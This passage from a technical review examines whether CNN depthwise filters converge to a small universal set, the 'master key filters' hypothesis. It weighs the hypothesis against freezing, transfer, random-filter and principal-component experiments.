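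Replacing ConvNeXt V2's depthwise filters with eight random 7×7 patterns reduced its accuracy to about 0.1%, no better than guessing. Random patterns resemble hardly any learned filters, so the result shows that the network needs filters close to its own, but not that those filters fall into eight natural types.

### Training with eight frozen shapes

Babaiee and colleagues also trained networks in which the eight shapes stayed fixed and only b and the rest of the network could change. They compared them with ordinary networks, with and without a form of pre-training called FCMAE, in which a network learns to fill in hidden parts of images:

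| Network | Eight frozen shapes | Ordinary, no pre-training | Ordinary, FCMAE pre-training |
|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt V2 Pico | 80.2% | 79.7% | 80.3% |
| ConvNeXt V2 Tiny | 82.7% | 82.5% | 82.9% |
| ConvNeXt V2 Base | 84.6% | 84.3% | 84.9% |
| ConvNeXt V2 Large | 85.4% | 84.5% | 85.8% |
| HorNet Tiny | 81.8% | 82.3% | – |

The right baseline for ConvNeXt V2 depends on how the frozen networks' other weights were initialized. Babaiee and colleagues describe the networks as trained from scratch, which would mean that freezing the eight shapes improved accuracy by 0.2 to 0.9 points. But Lindeberg and colleagues, who include two of the same researchers, later obtained the same 82.7% for Tiny when the other weights came from FCMAE pre-training. If the earlier networks also started from those weights, freezing the shapes lowered accuracy by 0.1 to 0.4 points. The 2025 results have no error bars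 because repeated training on ImageNet would have been too expensive.

The loss is small even in the less favourable case, but the other layers have many more weights that can adapt. ConvNeXt V2 Tiny has about 325,000 weights in its depthwise filters and 26 million in its pointwise layers. Good accuracy after retraining shows that eight shapes are enough for the task, but the filters of an ordinary network may not converge to those eight.

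The eight shapes were most helpful on small datasets. These are some of the results for ConvNeXt, where Femto is a much smaller version than Tiny:

| Dataset | Training images | Network | Ordinary training | Filters transferred from ImageNet | Eight frozen shapes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 50,000 | Femto | 96.9% | 97.1% | 96.3% |
| STL-10 | 5,000 | Femto | 80.4% | 83.2% | 83.1% |
| Oxford Pets | 3,680 | Femto | 36.3% | 56.0% | 66.4% |
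| Oxford Pets | 3,680 | Tiny | 65.4% | 80.1% | 81.8% |
| Oxford Flowers | 2,040 | Femto | 66.0% | 73.2% | 77.7% |
| Oxford Flowers | 2,040 | Tiny | 75.7% | 81.8% | 85.1% |

The gains are large on the two smaller datasets, where two other network sizes gave similar results. But the eight shapes also come from ImageNet networks, so the last two columns both use knowledge from ImageNet. The eight may do better than the full set of transferred filters because they are less noisy. On CIFAR-10, which has more training data, they do slightly worse than ordinary training.

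### Models of the eight shapes

In a 2025 study, revised in 2026, Lindeberg and colleagues replaced the eight extracted shapes with formulas. They based these on a discrete version of the Gaussian blob, designed for pixel grids. This blob models Filter 8 and, at σ = 0.6, gives about 52% of the weight to the centre pixel, 9% to each of the four nearest neighbours and 1.6% to each corner of the surrounding 3×3 square.

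The other models start from such a blob T, where m is the horizontal position:

| Model | Formula (horizontal version) |
|---|---|
| Shifted difference | T(m + 1) − T(m), or T(m) − T(m − 1) |
| Centred difference | (T(m + 1) − T(m − 1)) / 2 |
| Sharpening filter | a single 1 at the centre, minus γ times the Laplacian of T |

In the Laplacian, second differences replace the second derivatives, and γ is about 0.52. Each of these models needs a value for σ, and most of the methods for choosing it allow different horizontal and vertical values.

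To measure a filter's position and width, Lindeberg and colleagues treat the absolute values of its weights as masses. The horizontal mean and variance are

M = Σ x·|h(x, y)| / Σ |h(x, y)|

V = Σ x²·|h(x, y)| / Σ |h(x, y)| − M²

For a −1 at x = 0 and a +1 at x = 1, M is ½ and V is ¼. The measured offsets of Filters 1 to 4 are between 0.56 and 0.69, roughly half a pixel. For a smooth first Gaussian derivative, the variance along the direction of the derivative is twice the variance across it. The ratio of these variances is 2.08 for Filter 5 and 2.05 for Filter 6.

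These measures are sensitive to small weights near the border, because a weight three pixels from the centre contributes nine times as much to the variance as an equal weight one pixel away. Filter 8 has a horizontal variance of 2.38, which falls to 0.70 when its background of about −0.04 is removed. Lindeberg and colleagues also multiply the weights by a window with the expected shape of the filter, which reduces the influence of the outer weights.

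### Matching spread or matching weights

Lindeberg and colleagues compared six ways to choose σ. For each one, they put copies of the modelled shapes into a trained ConvNeXt V2 Tiny and measured its accuracy without retraining:

| Method | How it chooses σ | ImageNet accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| A | converts the measured spread with formulas for continuous Gaussians | 63.96% |
| B | finds the discrete model with the same measured spread | 65.70% |
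| C1 | minimises the absolute differences between weights | 62.70% |
| C2 | as C1, but with the same σ in both directions | 60.97% |
| D1 | minimises the squared differences between weights | 62.33% |
| D2 | as D1, but with the same σ in both directions | 63.80% |

For Filter 8, the windowed horizontal variance is 0.152. A continuous Gaussian multiplied by a window of its own shape has a variance of σ²/2, so Method A gives σ = √(2 × 0.152) = 0.55. Method B gives 0.61. According to Lindeberg and colleagues, Method B works better because filters this narrow cover only a few pixels, where continuous formulas are inaccurate.

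Method B probably outperforms direct fitting because the models don't exactly match the learned shapes. The middle row of Filter 5 is 0.20, 0.20, 0.54, −0.03, −0.53, −0.20, −0.22. A smoothed difference can't have both such strong weights beside the centre and such long, flat tails, so the D1 fit widens σ to 1.30. Method B's window reduces the influence of the tails, which gives a σ of 1.11. On Filter 8, which fits its model well, all the methods roughly agree.

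A close fit to the eight shapes also doesn't guarantee a close fit to the thousands of filters they replace. D1 has one more adjustable value than D2, so it can always match the eight shapes at least as closely, yet it gave lower accuracy. However, the comparison covers only one network, and Method B leads the best alternative by less than two points.

Replacing the extracted shapes with formulas affects accuracy more than the choice of method does. The same network had 76.7% accuracy with the eight extracted filters, 11 points more than with the best formulas. One likely reason is that the positive and negative weights of a filter modelled as a difference have to balance, while Filter 1 has 0.94 on one side and −0.23 on the other. Adding the constant b can't correct this because it changes all 49 weights equally.

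Retraining removes most of the gap. Lindeberg and colleagues froze the shapes, trained the rest of the network for 300 epochs and averaged three runs:

| ConvNeXt V2 Tiny | ImageNet accuracy | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Original, with trainable filters | 82.79% | 0.09 |
| Eight extracted shapes, frozen | 82.70% | 0.02 |
| Eight modelled shapes, frozen | 82.55% | 0.03 |
| Modelled shapes with trainable σ | 82.61% | 0.06 |

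The modelled shapes score about 0.25 points lower, a difference that is small in practice but larger than the variation between runs would explain. The difference between the original and the extracted shapes is too small to be sure of with three runs.

### What the frozen networks inherited

Lindeberg and colleagues gave these networks two kinds of information from earlier training, so the networks did not have to learn from scratch how to use the eight shapes. All the weights outside the depthwise filters started from the FCMAE pre-trained network, which had learned its own depthwise filters. The type of filter in each channel was whichever of the eight models was closest to the filter learned in that channel by a fully trained ConvNeXt V2 Tiny. If the Tiny network had also started from the FCMAE weights, as is usual for ConvNeXt V2, its channels would largely correspond to those of the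 new networks, and each pointwise layer would have received roughly the kind of input it was already adapted to.

The experiment therefore shows that eight shapes in suitable places can replace the learned filters. Neither study reports a test of how much the places matter. Researchers could run one by shuffling the shapes among the channels of each layer, keeping the number of each shape the same, and training from random weights.

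The mix of types is also uneven. The blob accounts for 4,176 of the 6,624 filters, or 63%, and the sharpening filter for another 14%. Filters 1 to 4 together make up only 10%. A comparison with a network that has blobs in every channel would show how much the other seven shapes add after retraining.

The blob category probably contains several kinds of filter. Almost all 768 filters in the last layer of ConvNeXt V2 Tiny are crosses, but none of the eight shapes is a true cross. The blob is the likely substitute because it also has positive weights on all four sides of its centre. When Lindeberg and colleagues let σ vary from filter to filter during training, it averaged 0.8 for the blobs, with a standard deviation of about 0.5, and varied less for the other shapes.

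### Why eight?

The number eight depends partly on what counts as a separate shape. The fit treats a filter and its negative as the same shape. If rotated versions also counted as one shape, only four would remain: the blob, the sharpening filter, the centred difference and the shifted difference. The flat square that b adds could also count as a ninth.

The search also considered only candidates along the autoencoder's single line of shapes, which may leave out useful ones. There are about 537 million ways to choose eight candidates from 50, but removing them one at a time tests only 1,239 sets on the way down to eight. This process can discard a shape that would have been valuable in a smaller set. For example, a compromise between two shapes is unnecessary while both are available, but it may be the best choice when only one of the three can be kept.

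A bend in the accuracy curve shows where removing more types starts to substantially reduce accuracy in a network that cannot adapt, but it does not necessarily mark a natural number of types. With retraining, the bend could come earlier or disappear. Babaiee and colleagues could have tested this directly by training networks with four, six or twelve frozen shapes, but they did not. They also did not run a separate search on HorNet, on smaller filters, or on networks trained on data other than ImageNet. The similar result for ConvNeXt V2 Pico is good evidence that the set is reproducible within one design, but "universal" is a much broader claim.

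Lindeberg and colleagues' theory doesn't single out eight either. Subtracting one shifted difference from its neighbour gives a second difference:

(T(m + 1) − T(m)) − (T(m) − T(m − 1)) = T(m + 1) − 2T(m) + T(m − 1)

Second derivatives may be missing from the eight filters because the network might build them from Filters 1 to 4. Combining these filters can't produce the mixed second derivative, which is needed for second derivatives at angles other than horizontal and vertical, so Lindeberg and colleagues suggest adding it as a ninth filter. They caution that each depthwise filter acts on its own channel, so a network can't combine the filters that directly.

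### Other small sets

*Convolutional Neural Networks Do Work with Pre-Defined Filters* (2024) tests a different small set, 16 fixed 3×3 edge filters. These span eight dimensions, but eight is simply the maximum for 3×3 filters whose weights add up to zero.

*Enhancing Generalization in Convolutional Neural Networks through Regularization* (Linse, Brückner and Martinetz, 2024) tests different numbers of filters in a modified ResNet-18. Every channel passes through all the filters in a fixed set of 3×3 edge and line detectors, followed by ReLU and a trainable pointwise layer, so there is no need to choose a filter type for each channel. On ImageNet, nine filters gave 67.59% accuracy and 18 gave 70.16%, compared with 69.60% for the ordinary ResNet-18. The 18-filter version has twice as many trainable parameters as the ordinary network, which may explain its higher accuracy.

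Linse and colleagues found that using at least nine filters worked best on four small datasets, but that the number of dimensions the filters spanned, out of a possible nine, mattered little. On Oxford Flowers, nine fixed filters raised accuracy from 73.4% to 84.3%, a gain in the same range as those from the eight master key filters. The advantage on small datasets is therefore not specific to those eight shapes.

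For standard 3×3 filters, *The Mechanics of CNN Filtering with Rectification* (2025) reports that most of the energy (the sum of the squared weights) in ResNet-50 and VGG16 lies in three patterns: a flat square, a horizontal gradient and a vertical gradient. Each filter combines these patterns in its own proportions, so filters can vary much more than if each copied one shape from a list. Keeping only the lowest-frequency patterns still reduced accuracy significantly before retraining.

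Even simpler shapes can be enough for many filters. In *Parameter-Efficient 3D Segmentation of Liver and Liver tumors*, Alkhadrawi and Mahmoud (2026) replaced learned depthwise filters in medical segmentation networks with fixed one-pixel shifts, much like Filter 1. On two-dimensional endoscopy images, they replaced between 29% and 84% of the filters, with five seeds for each arrangement. Accuracy did not differ significantly between these arrangements, but it was worse when they replaced every filter. When they penalised nonzero weights in the 3D network, filters deep in the decoder kept fewer than two nonzero weights each, while those in the encoder kept more than five. The number of shapes a network needs may therefore vary between its layers, which a single search over the whole network can't show.

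Some ConvMixers are nearly as accurate with frozen random filters as with learned ones, according to *Structured Initialization for Attention in Vision Transformers* (2024) and *Rethinking the Role of Spatial Mixing* (2025). High accuracy with eight frozen shapes therefore doesn't by itself show that those shapes are special.

As of December 2026, no independent group appears to have repeated the search for the eight filters. The closest follow-up is from Lindeberg's own laboratory. Filter 8 had led Lindeberg and colleagues to suggest that adding a plain Gaussian might help networks built from Gaussian derivatives. Perzanowski and Lindeberg (2026) tried this in *Scale-invariant Gaussian derivative residual networks* and found that it sometimes helped, for example on a version of the STL-10 dataset with rescaled images. This is evidence that the plain Gaussian can be useful, but the experiment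 did not test whether trained filters converge to eight shapes.

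## Testing whether filter shape matters by transferring, freezing and randomising

Babaiee and colleagues found that a network with eight frozen shapes can be about as accurate as one with trainable filters, but that result alone doesn't show how much the shapes contribute. To measure this, researchers give a new network ready-made filters, freeze them, train everything else and compare accuracies. The filters can come from a network trained on the same images, a network trained on other images, or a random number generator.

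### Copying whole layers

Yosinski, Clune and colleagues ran the basic experiment in *How transferable are features in deep neural networks?* (2014). They trained an eight-layer network much like AlexNet on half of ImageNet's classes. They then copied its first n layers into a new network, froze them, and trained the remaining layers from random weights on the other half. If the new network did as well as one trained normally on that half, they called the copied layers general.

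A drop in accuracy could have two causes. The copied layers might be too specific to the first set of classes, or the new upper layers might not learn to work with the frozen lower ones. Yosinski and colleagues separated these causes with a self-transfer baseline, in which they froze a network's own lower layers and trained new upper layers on the same images, so that any loss in accuracy couldn't come from a change of task.

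They first split the 1,000 classes at random into two groups of 500, with about 645,000 images each. Ordinary training gave 62.5% accuracy.

| Layers copied | Self-transfer | Transfer from the other half |
|---|---|---|
| 1 or 2 | no loss | almost no loss |
| 3 | some loss | slight loss |
| 4 or 5 | largest loss | clear loss, mostly present in self-transfer too |
| 6 or 7 | almost no loss | clear loss, mostly from specificity |

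Yosinski and colleagues call the problem in the middle layers fragile co-adaptation. Neighbouring layers had adjusted to each other during joint training, and retraining only the upper layers did not restore that fit. The drop in performance disappeared when the copied layers were also trained.

The second split separated 551 man-made classes from 449 natural ones. With seven layers copied, accuracy fell by 25 percentage points, compared with 8 for the random split. This result became the best-known evidence that deep layers specialise.

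However, it provides little evidence about filter shapes, because copying a standard layer copies both its filters and the channels they connect, and either could be unsuitable for the new task. Layers 6 and 7, where specificity caused most of the loss on the random split, are fully connected and have no filters.

### Copying only the depthwise filters

Depthwise-separable networks let researchers copy the spatial filters and leave the channel mixing free to adapt. In *The Master Key Filters Hypothesis*, Babaiee and colleagues did this with ConvNeXt Tiny, using the same man-made and natural classes. They hypothesise that some sets of filters suit visual data in general, and that depthwise filters tend to converge to such sets whatever the dataset, task or architecture. If the first claim is right, even the deepest filters trained on the man-made classes should work for the natural ones.

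| Frozen depthwise filters | Accuracy on natural classes |
|---|---|
| None (ordinary training) | 86.9% |
| All, from the man-made network | 86.9% |
| The same filters, shuffled across layers | 86.2% |
| Only those of the first three layers, repeated | 86.9% |

The last result is the most surprising, because the 288 filters in ConvNeXt Tiny's first three layers must repeat 23 times to fill all 6,624 places. If ConvNeXt Tiny's cross-shaped filters are mostly in its late layers, as in ConvNeXt V2 Tiny, the network does not need them as long as its other weights are trained with the substitutes in place.

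Babaiee and colleagues take these results as evidence that the filters are general. The results could equally mean that the network is not very sensitive to its filters, since even shuffling them caused a drop of only 0.7 points.

The contrast with 2014 is also not very direct, because the two experiments left different amounts of the network free to adapt. The depthwise filters hold only about 1% of ConvNeXt Tiny's weights, so nearly the whole network could still adapt with them frozen. In the 2014 network with seven frozen layers, only the final classifier could adapt.

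For a closer comparison, Babaiee and colleagues copied and froze all 49 convolutional layers of ResNet-50, a standard network. It kept 92.5% of its original accuracy, equivalent to a fall from 80% to 74%. ResNet-18 and ResNet-34 kept much less, not far from the 2014 result. Since these smaller ResNets also have shortcuts, they conclude that shortcuts are not the main reason for the better transfer. They also argue that if specialisation were inherent to deep layers, the deeper and more accurate ResNets should show more of it.

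A simpler explanation for the difference between ResNets may be the number of features their classifiers receive. ResNet-50 and larger versions provide 2,048, while ResNet-18 and ResNet-34 provide 512. With four times as many frozen features, a classifier is more likely to have some that are useful, however specialised each is.

Babaiee and colleagues also reversed the 2014 procedure in ResNet-18, freezing layers from the output end and training the earlier ones. By the original reasoning, the results would imply that late layers are general and early layers specialised. The drop in accuracy therefore depends on how much of the network is frozen as well as which layers, so it is a poor measure of specialisation on its own.

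### Transfers between datasets

For a wider test, Babaiee and colleagues trained ConvNeXt Femto, a small version with 12 depthwise layers, on six datasets and ImageNet. They then moved all the depthwise filters from each dataset's network to new networks for the other datasets. The table lists the datasets from largest to smallest, with the accuracy when filters were transferred from the same dataset and the change, in percentage points, when they came from another.

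| Target | Self-transfer | ImageNet | Food | Sketch | CIFAR-10 | STL-10 | Pets | Flowers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Food | 87.3% | +0.3 | – | −1.2 | −3.7 | −5.5 | −9.1 | −8.2 |
| Sketch | 66.6% | +0.5 | 0.0 | – | −1.4 | −2.5 | −5.0 | −5.6 |
| CIFAR-10 | 97.1% | 0.0 | −0.1 | +0.1 | – | −0.7 | −1.1 | −1.3 |
| STL-10 | 82.7% | +0.5 | +1.2 | +1.9 | +2.5 | – | −3.4 | −3.4 |
| Pets | 52.4% | +3.6 | +9.5 | +11.5 | +4.4 | +7.6 | – | −7.2 |
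| Flowers | 69.1% | +4.1 | +2.5 | +2.3 | +4.2 | +2.7 | −0.1 | – |

The self-transfer baseline matters most for Pets, where ordinary training reached only 36.3%. Reusing the network's own filters raised this to 52.4%, because the second round of training began with trained filters. Filters from Food gave 61.9%, which is 25.6 points above ordinary training, but only 9.5 of those points come from using Food's filters instead of the network's own.

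Every entry above the diagonal is negative, and most entries below it are positive. Filters trained on photographs of food improve the classification of cats and dogs, while filters trained on flowers worsen the classification of food. Babaiee and colleagues conclude that larger, more varied datasets produce more general filters, whatever the images show.

The networks also differed in how many updates their filters received. Each network trained for 300 epochs, so the Food network processed about 37 times as many images as the Flowers network and made about 37 times as many updates. The Flowers filters may do badly on other datasets because they are still close to their random starting values. Training every source network for the same number of steps would help separate the effect of dataset size from the effect of training length.

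ImageNet also doesn't fit the pattern well. It is by far the largest source and contains 118 classes of dogs, yet its filters helped Pets less than those from Food, Sketch, STL-10 or even CIFAR-10. Sketch and CIFAR-10 have the same number of training images, but Sketch still lost 1.4 points with CIFAR-10's filters. Either something besides size affects how well filters transfer, or the results vary considerably between runs.

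Babaiee and colleagues state that no two datasets harmed each other, which would be unexpected if filters were specific to their domain. Their table contains two exceptions. Food and CIFAR-10 lowered each other's accuracy, by 3.7 points on Food and 0.1 on CIFAR-10, as did Pets and Flowers, by 7.2 points on Pets and 0.1 on Flowers. The 0.1-point losses amount to about ten CIFAR-10 test images and six Flowers images, well within chance. The claim is therefore wrong as stated, but no pair shows clear harm in both directions.

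The layer-by-layer results for Food and Pets also differ from the 2014 results. Pets accuracy rose as Babaiee and colleagues copied more of the Food network's depthwise layers, up to about the eighth, and then stayed roughly level even when they copied the deepest filters.

### Transfers between designs

Babaiee and colleagues next moved filters into ConvNeXt Femto from other networks trained on ImageNet, again with Pets as the target:

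| Source of the filters | Accuracy on Pets |
|---|---|
| ConvNeXt Femto | 56.0% |
| ConvNeXt Tiny | 67.0% |
| ConvNeXt Large | 66.5% |
| HorNet Tiny | 60.3% |
| HorNet Small | 63.3% |
| HorNet Large | 58.8% |

Filters from every larger network were better than Femto's own, including those from the HorNets, whose blocks work quite differently. This is good evidence that depthwise filters don't have to come from a network of the same design.

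The transfer to Femto is weaker evidence about deep filters. Babaiee and colleagues stacked all of a source network's filters and filled Femto from the beginning of the stack. Femto has room for 2,208 filters, and the first seven layers of ConvNeXt Large contain more than that. If the stack ran from input to output, Femto received no filters from Large's other 29 layers.

The design of the source network still matters. In the last transfer, Babaiee and colleagues changed both design and dataset, moving filters from a HorNet Tiny trained on Food to a ConvNeXt Femto for Pets. Accuracy was 55.5%, 3.1 points higher than with self-transfer but 6.4 points lower than with filters from a ConvNeXt Femto trained on Food.

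### Freezing the pointwise layers

Freezing the pointwise layers and training the depthwise filters had a very different effect. These are the results when each ConvNeXt Femto reused its own weights:

| Dataset | Ordinary training | Own depthwise filters frozen | Own pointwise layers frozen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Food | 87.6% | 87.3% | 63.6% |
| Sketch | 66.6% | 66.6% | 47.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | 96.9% | 97.1% | 87.7% |
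| STL-10 | 80.4% | 82.7% | 70.5% |
| Pets | 36.3% | 52.4% | 43.6% |
| Flowers | 66.0% | 69.1% | 57.0% |

Babaiee and colleagues report that freezing the pointwise layers consistently lowered accuracy, although the Pets network did better than with ordinary training. Using pointwise layers from other datasets usually lowered accuracy by less than five more points, so most of the loss came from freezing the layers rather than from changing the dataset. The researchers suggest fragile co-adaptation as the cause. The depthwise filters trained around the frozen layers were also noisier than usual.

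Pointwise layers hold most of a network's weights, so freezing them leaves the network much less room to adapt. The resulting losses don't prove that pointwise layers are specialised. Likewise, depthwise filters may be easy to freeze because they hold so few weights.

### What each comparison can show

If filters from one network work in another, they are sufficient for its task, but their shapes may not be necessary, because many other filters might have worked too. Testing this requires a comparison with random filters, which Babaiee and colleagues don't report for their transfers.

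As in comparisons between networks, random filters as smooth as the trained ones are a stricter control than white noise.

| Comparison | Result | What it supports |
|---|---|---|
| Self-transfer and ordinary training | self-transfer worse | the other layers have trouble training around frozen ones |
| Transfer and self-transfer | equal | the transferred filters are sufficient for the new task |
| Transfer and self-transfer | transfer worse | the transferred filters suit the task less well, or trained for too short a time |
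| White noise and trained filters | equal | the rest of the network can make up for the filters' shapes |
| Smooth noise and trained filters | equal | general properties such as smoothness are enough |
| Smooth noise and trained filters | smooth noise worse | more specific features of the shapes matter |

None of these results would establish the second part of the master key hypothesis, that networks converge to the same filters, because two networks can have different filters and still work equally well with each other's.

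### When random filters are enough

In the 2014 experiments, accuracy fell quickly when Yosinski and colleagues froze one or two layers of random filters, and it was near chance with three or more. They caution that different settings might have helped, since the network with three random layers failed to train at all. Freezing the random layers fixed how channels combined as well as the filters' shapes.

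In *The Power of Linear Combinations* (2023), Gavrikov and Keuper froze only the spatial filters at their random starting values and left the pointwise layers trainable. On ImageNet, accuracy fell by between 3.21 and 8.19 percentage points for ResNet-50, three of its variants and MobileNets, but by 35.34 points for ResNet-18. On CIFAR-10, it fell by less than two points for ResNet-50, ResNet-101, a Wide ResNet and MobileNetV2, but by at least 16 for ResNet-18 and similar networks.

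The networks with small losses have a pointwise layer after each spatial one, and this layer can combine random filters into useful ones. Take two filters of two weights each, (2, 1) and (1, 1), applied to the same channel. Neither detects edges, but multiplying their outputs by −2 and 3 and adding them gives the same result as the filter

−2 · (2, 1) + 3 · (1, 1) = (−1, 1)

which is an edge filter. ResNet-18 has no pointwise layers in the right places to do this.

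To test the explanation, Gavrikov and Keuper replaced each spatial layer of a ResNet-18d, a variant with only 3×3 filters, with a larger one followed directly by a pointwise layer. The pointwise layer reduced the output to the original number of channels. They trained each version on ImageNet once:

| Spatial units, relative to the original | Random filters, frozen | Trained filters |
|---|---|---|
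| Original network, no added pointwise layers | 37.85% | 72.60% |
| 1 times as many | 61.28% | 71.82% |
| 8 times | 71.30% | 71.88% |
| 64 times | 72.46% | 71.94% |
| 128 times | 72.31% | – |

Adding the pointwise layers alone recovered more than 23 points. A unit with c input channels and 3×3 filters has 9c weights, so 9c random units can normally be combined to produce any such unit. When a layer has as many outputs as inputs, this is nine times the usual number of units. With eight times the usual number, the frozen network was already within 0.6 points of the trained one.

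Gavrikov and Keuper conclude that learning spatial filters brings little benefit in such networks. But the combined filters are not random. One combined filter in the first layer changed from noise to a square and then to a Gaussian-like blob as the number of random units grew. The network still learned shapes, through its pointwise weights. The experiment shows that the spatial weights don't need to be trained, but it doesn't show that the shapes of the combined filters are unimportant.

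In a small ResNet for CIFAR-10, random filters also lost their slight advantage over trained ones when Gavrikov and Keuper put batch normalisation and ReLU between the spatial and pointwise layers, as is common in ordinary networks. Accuracy was then 93.26% with random filters and 94.72% with trained ones.

### Width and filter size

Wider networks have more random filters to combine. Gavrikov and Keuper gave a ResNet-20 for CIFAR-10 one pointwise layer after each spatial layer and found that frozen random filters matched trained ones at a width of about 128 channels, compared with the usual 16. Adding depth had the same effect, but only at about 260 layers. Larger filters widened the gap between random and trained filters because they have more weights to reproduce.

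Depthwise layers are harder to compensate for. Each filter acts on a different channel, so the next layer can combine two filters into a new one only if their channels carry similar content. *Structured Initialization for Attention in Vision Transformers* relates this to the rank of the input, the number of channels that are independent of one another. Counting dimensions gives the condition: if D channels contain only r independent maps, random f×f filters can stand in for any others when

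D ≥ r · f²

With 384 channels, r can reach 42 for 3×3 filters but only 7 for 7×7 filters. Gavrikov and Keuper did not test ConvNeXt or HorNet, the 7×7 networks used for the master key hypothesis, so the small losses they found for MobileNets can't be extended to those designs.

*Rethinking the Role of Spatial Mixing* reports that frozen random spatial filters performed nearly as well as trained ones in ConvMixer and in ResNets converted to depthwise-separable form, and just as well in very wide ResNets. Networks in which only the spatial filters were trained did far worse. The random filters worked well even in networks that had to restore shuffled pixels to their original positions, a task that seems to depend on spatial filtering.

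The choice of fixed filters still matters. The converted ResNets applied nine filters to each channel. Accuracy fell considerably when every channel received the same nine random filters, fell further with box filters (all weights equal), and collapsed with filters that only copied the input. Nine random 3×3 filters can in principle be combined into any other 3×3 filter, so a limited range of possible filters does not explain the first drop. Perhaps some of the nine were nearly redundant, which would do little harm in one channel but a lot when every channel uses the same set.

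*Convolutional Initialization for Data-Efficient Vision Transformers* (2024) tested even simpler filters in ConvMixer, each with a single 1 at a random position and zeros elsewhere. These filters only shift the feature map, but the network did about as well with them as with learned filters. Box filters again did worse, because they are all alike and combining them can't produce a new filter.

### Smooth random filters

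Trockman, Willmott and Kolter (2022), in *Understanding the Covariance Structure of Convolutional Filters*, provide the most informative comparison for large depthwise filters. They designed random filters as better starting weights and also tested them frozen. Like trained filters in general, these random filters are smooth, usually have their largest weights near the centre, and are broader in deeper layers, but they don't copy any particular trained filter.

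On CIFAR-10, an eight-layer ConvMixer gave these accuracies after 200 epochs, averaged over three runs:

| Filter size | Ordinary training | White noise, frozen | Trained filters, transferred and frozen | Smooth noise, frozen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3×3 | 93.08% | 92.38% | 92.47% | 92.09% |
| 7×7 | 92.86% | 90.70% | 92.36% | 92.83% |
| 9×9 | 92.65% | 90.04% | 92.05% | 93.00% |
| 15×15 | 91.79% | 87.64% | 90.94% | 93.02% |

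The loss from white noise grows from 0.7 points for 3×3 filters to more than four for 15×15 filters. Smooth noise removes the loss at the three larger sizes and does better than filters transferred from a trained network. In this network, a comparison with white noise alone would have suggested that learned shapes matter. Trockman and colleagues tuned the smooth noise on a ConvMixer for CIFAR-10, which may have given it some advantage.

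CIFAR-10 is also a weak test, because Babaiee and colleagues had seen no clear patterns in ConvMixer filters trained on it. Trockman and colleagues' ImageNet results, after 50 epochs, leave somewhat more room for shape. Here they also tried random filters with the same averages and correlations between weights as the trained filters in each layer:

| Frozen filters | ConvNeXt Atto | ConvNeXt Tiny | ConvMixer, 12 layers | ConvMixer, 24 layers |
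|---|---|---|---|---|
| White noise | 51.43% | 64.17% | 60.47% | 62.50% |
| Smooth noise | 64.52% | 75.21% | 64.43% | 66.57% |
| Noise with matched correlations | 66.71% | – | 65.08% | 67.91% |
| Trained filters, transferred | 67.29% | – | 66.11% | 68.66% |
| None (ordinary training) | 69.96% | 75.99% | 67.03% | 67.76% |

Matching the correlations accounts for 82% to 96% of the advantage of transferred filters over white noise. That leaves only 0.6 to 1.0 points for anything more specific, such as separate families of crosses and centre-surround filters. The gap can be larger early in training. After ten epochs, ConvNeXt Tiny had 45.32% accuracy with transferred filters and 41.54% with matched noise. These ImageNet figures have no error bars, so the smallest differences could be due to chance.

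Smoothness may not be the property that improves accuracy most. *Rethinking the Role of Spatial Mixing* found that smoothing the random filters of a ConvMixer made the network harder to fool with adversarial images but didn't change its accuracy on ordinary ones. Trockman and colleagues' filters were weighted towards the centre and varied with depth, as well as being smooth, and either of those other properties could explain the higher accuracy.

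ConvNeXt Tiny is the most relevant case for the master key hypothesis. In Trockman and colleagues' test, its accuracy fell by 11.8 points with white noise filters, so the successful transfer from man-made to natural classes probably depends on some property of trained filters. With smooth noise filters, accuracy fell by only 0.8 points, about as much as when Babaiee and colleagues shuffled the trained filters across layers. Until someone repeats Babaiee and colleagues' transfer with smooth random filters as a control, its success is equally compatible with a need for broadly smooth, centred filters and a need for particular master key shapes.

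## Why the same shapes recur

Separately trained networks repeatedly learn blobs, edge filters and centre-surround patterns. There are four main explanations: any smooth filters would look like this, the shapes come from the images, Gaussian derivatives are the best filters for vision, or the network's design favours certain shapes. More than one can be true, but each implies that different changes to the training or the network should alter the filters.

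### Components that all smooth filters share

Take a filter with only three weights in a row, each with a variance of 1. Suppose that neighbouring weights have a correlation of 0.5 and the two outer weights a correlation of 0.25. The covariance matrix is

```
1.00  0.50  0.25
0.50  1.00  0.50
0.25  0.50  1.00
```

A principal component is a pattern that this matrix only rescales, and the scaling factor is the component's variance. Multiplying the matrix by (1, 0, −1) gives (0.75, 0, −0.75), so this edge pattern is a component with a variance of 0.75. The other two have the form (1, a, 1). For them, the matrix gives 1.25 + 0.5a at the ends and 1 + a in the middle, so

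1 + a = a(1.25 + 0.5a)

The solutions are a = 1.19 and a = −1.69:

| Component | Pattern | Variance | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blur | (1, 1.19, 1) | 1.84 | 61% |
| Edge | (1, 0, −1) | 0.75 | 25% |
| Second difference | (1, −1.69, 1) | 0.41 | 14% |

These shapes hardly depend on the values 0.5 and 0.25. If correlations depend only on distance, reversing the order of the weights leaves the correlation matrix unchanged, so each component is either symmetric or antisymmetric. With three weights, the only antisymmetric pattern is the edge. The two symmetric patterns must be at right angles, so if one is a blur, the other's middle weight must have the opposite sign to its outer weights. The components run from smoothest to least smooth, starting with the blur, because neighbouring weights tend to agree.

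If the horizontal and vertical correlations multiply on a 3×3 grid, the components are products of the three patterns above. A blob explains 38% of the variance, two edge filters explain 15% each, and two line filters explain 8% each.

Shared components are therefore weak evidence that networks have learned the same features. Dyer and Kording (2023), in *Why the simplest explanation isn’t always the best*, give a more general warning about principal component analysis. They show that a single bell-shaped cloud of points, a mixture of several clouds, and a line drawing of a dinosaur can all have the same components. They also discuss Shinn's finding that smooth signals produce wave-like components even when nothing in the signals oscillates.

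In *On the universality of neural encodings in CNNs*, Guth and Ménard (2024) trained VGG networks with 3×3, 5×5 and 7×7 filters. From the second layer on, the filters had much the same components at every depth and filter size. The components were also similar across CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and shrunken ImageNet images, and were only slightly distorted when the ImageNet labels were random. Guth and Ménard regard this as a sign of a universal encoding of natural images, but smooth filters would give a similar result even without such an encoding. The first layer is more informative. Its components were different, so training can evidently produce filters that depart from the generic pattern.

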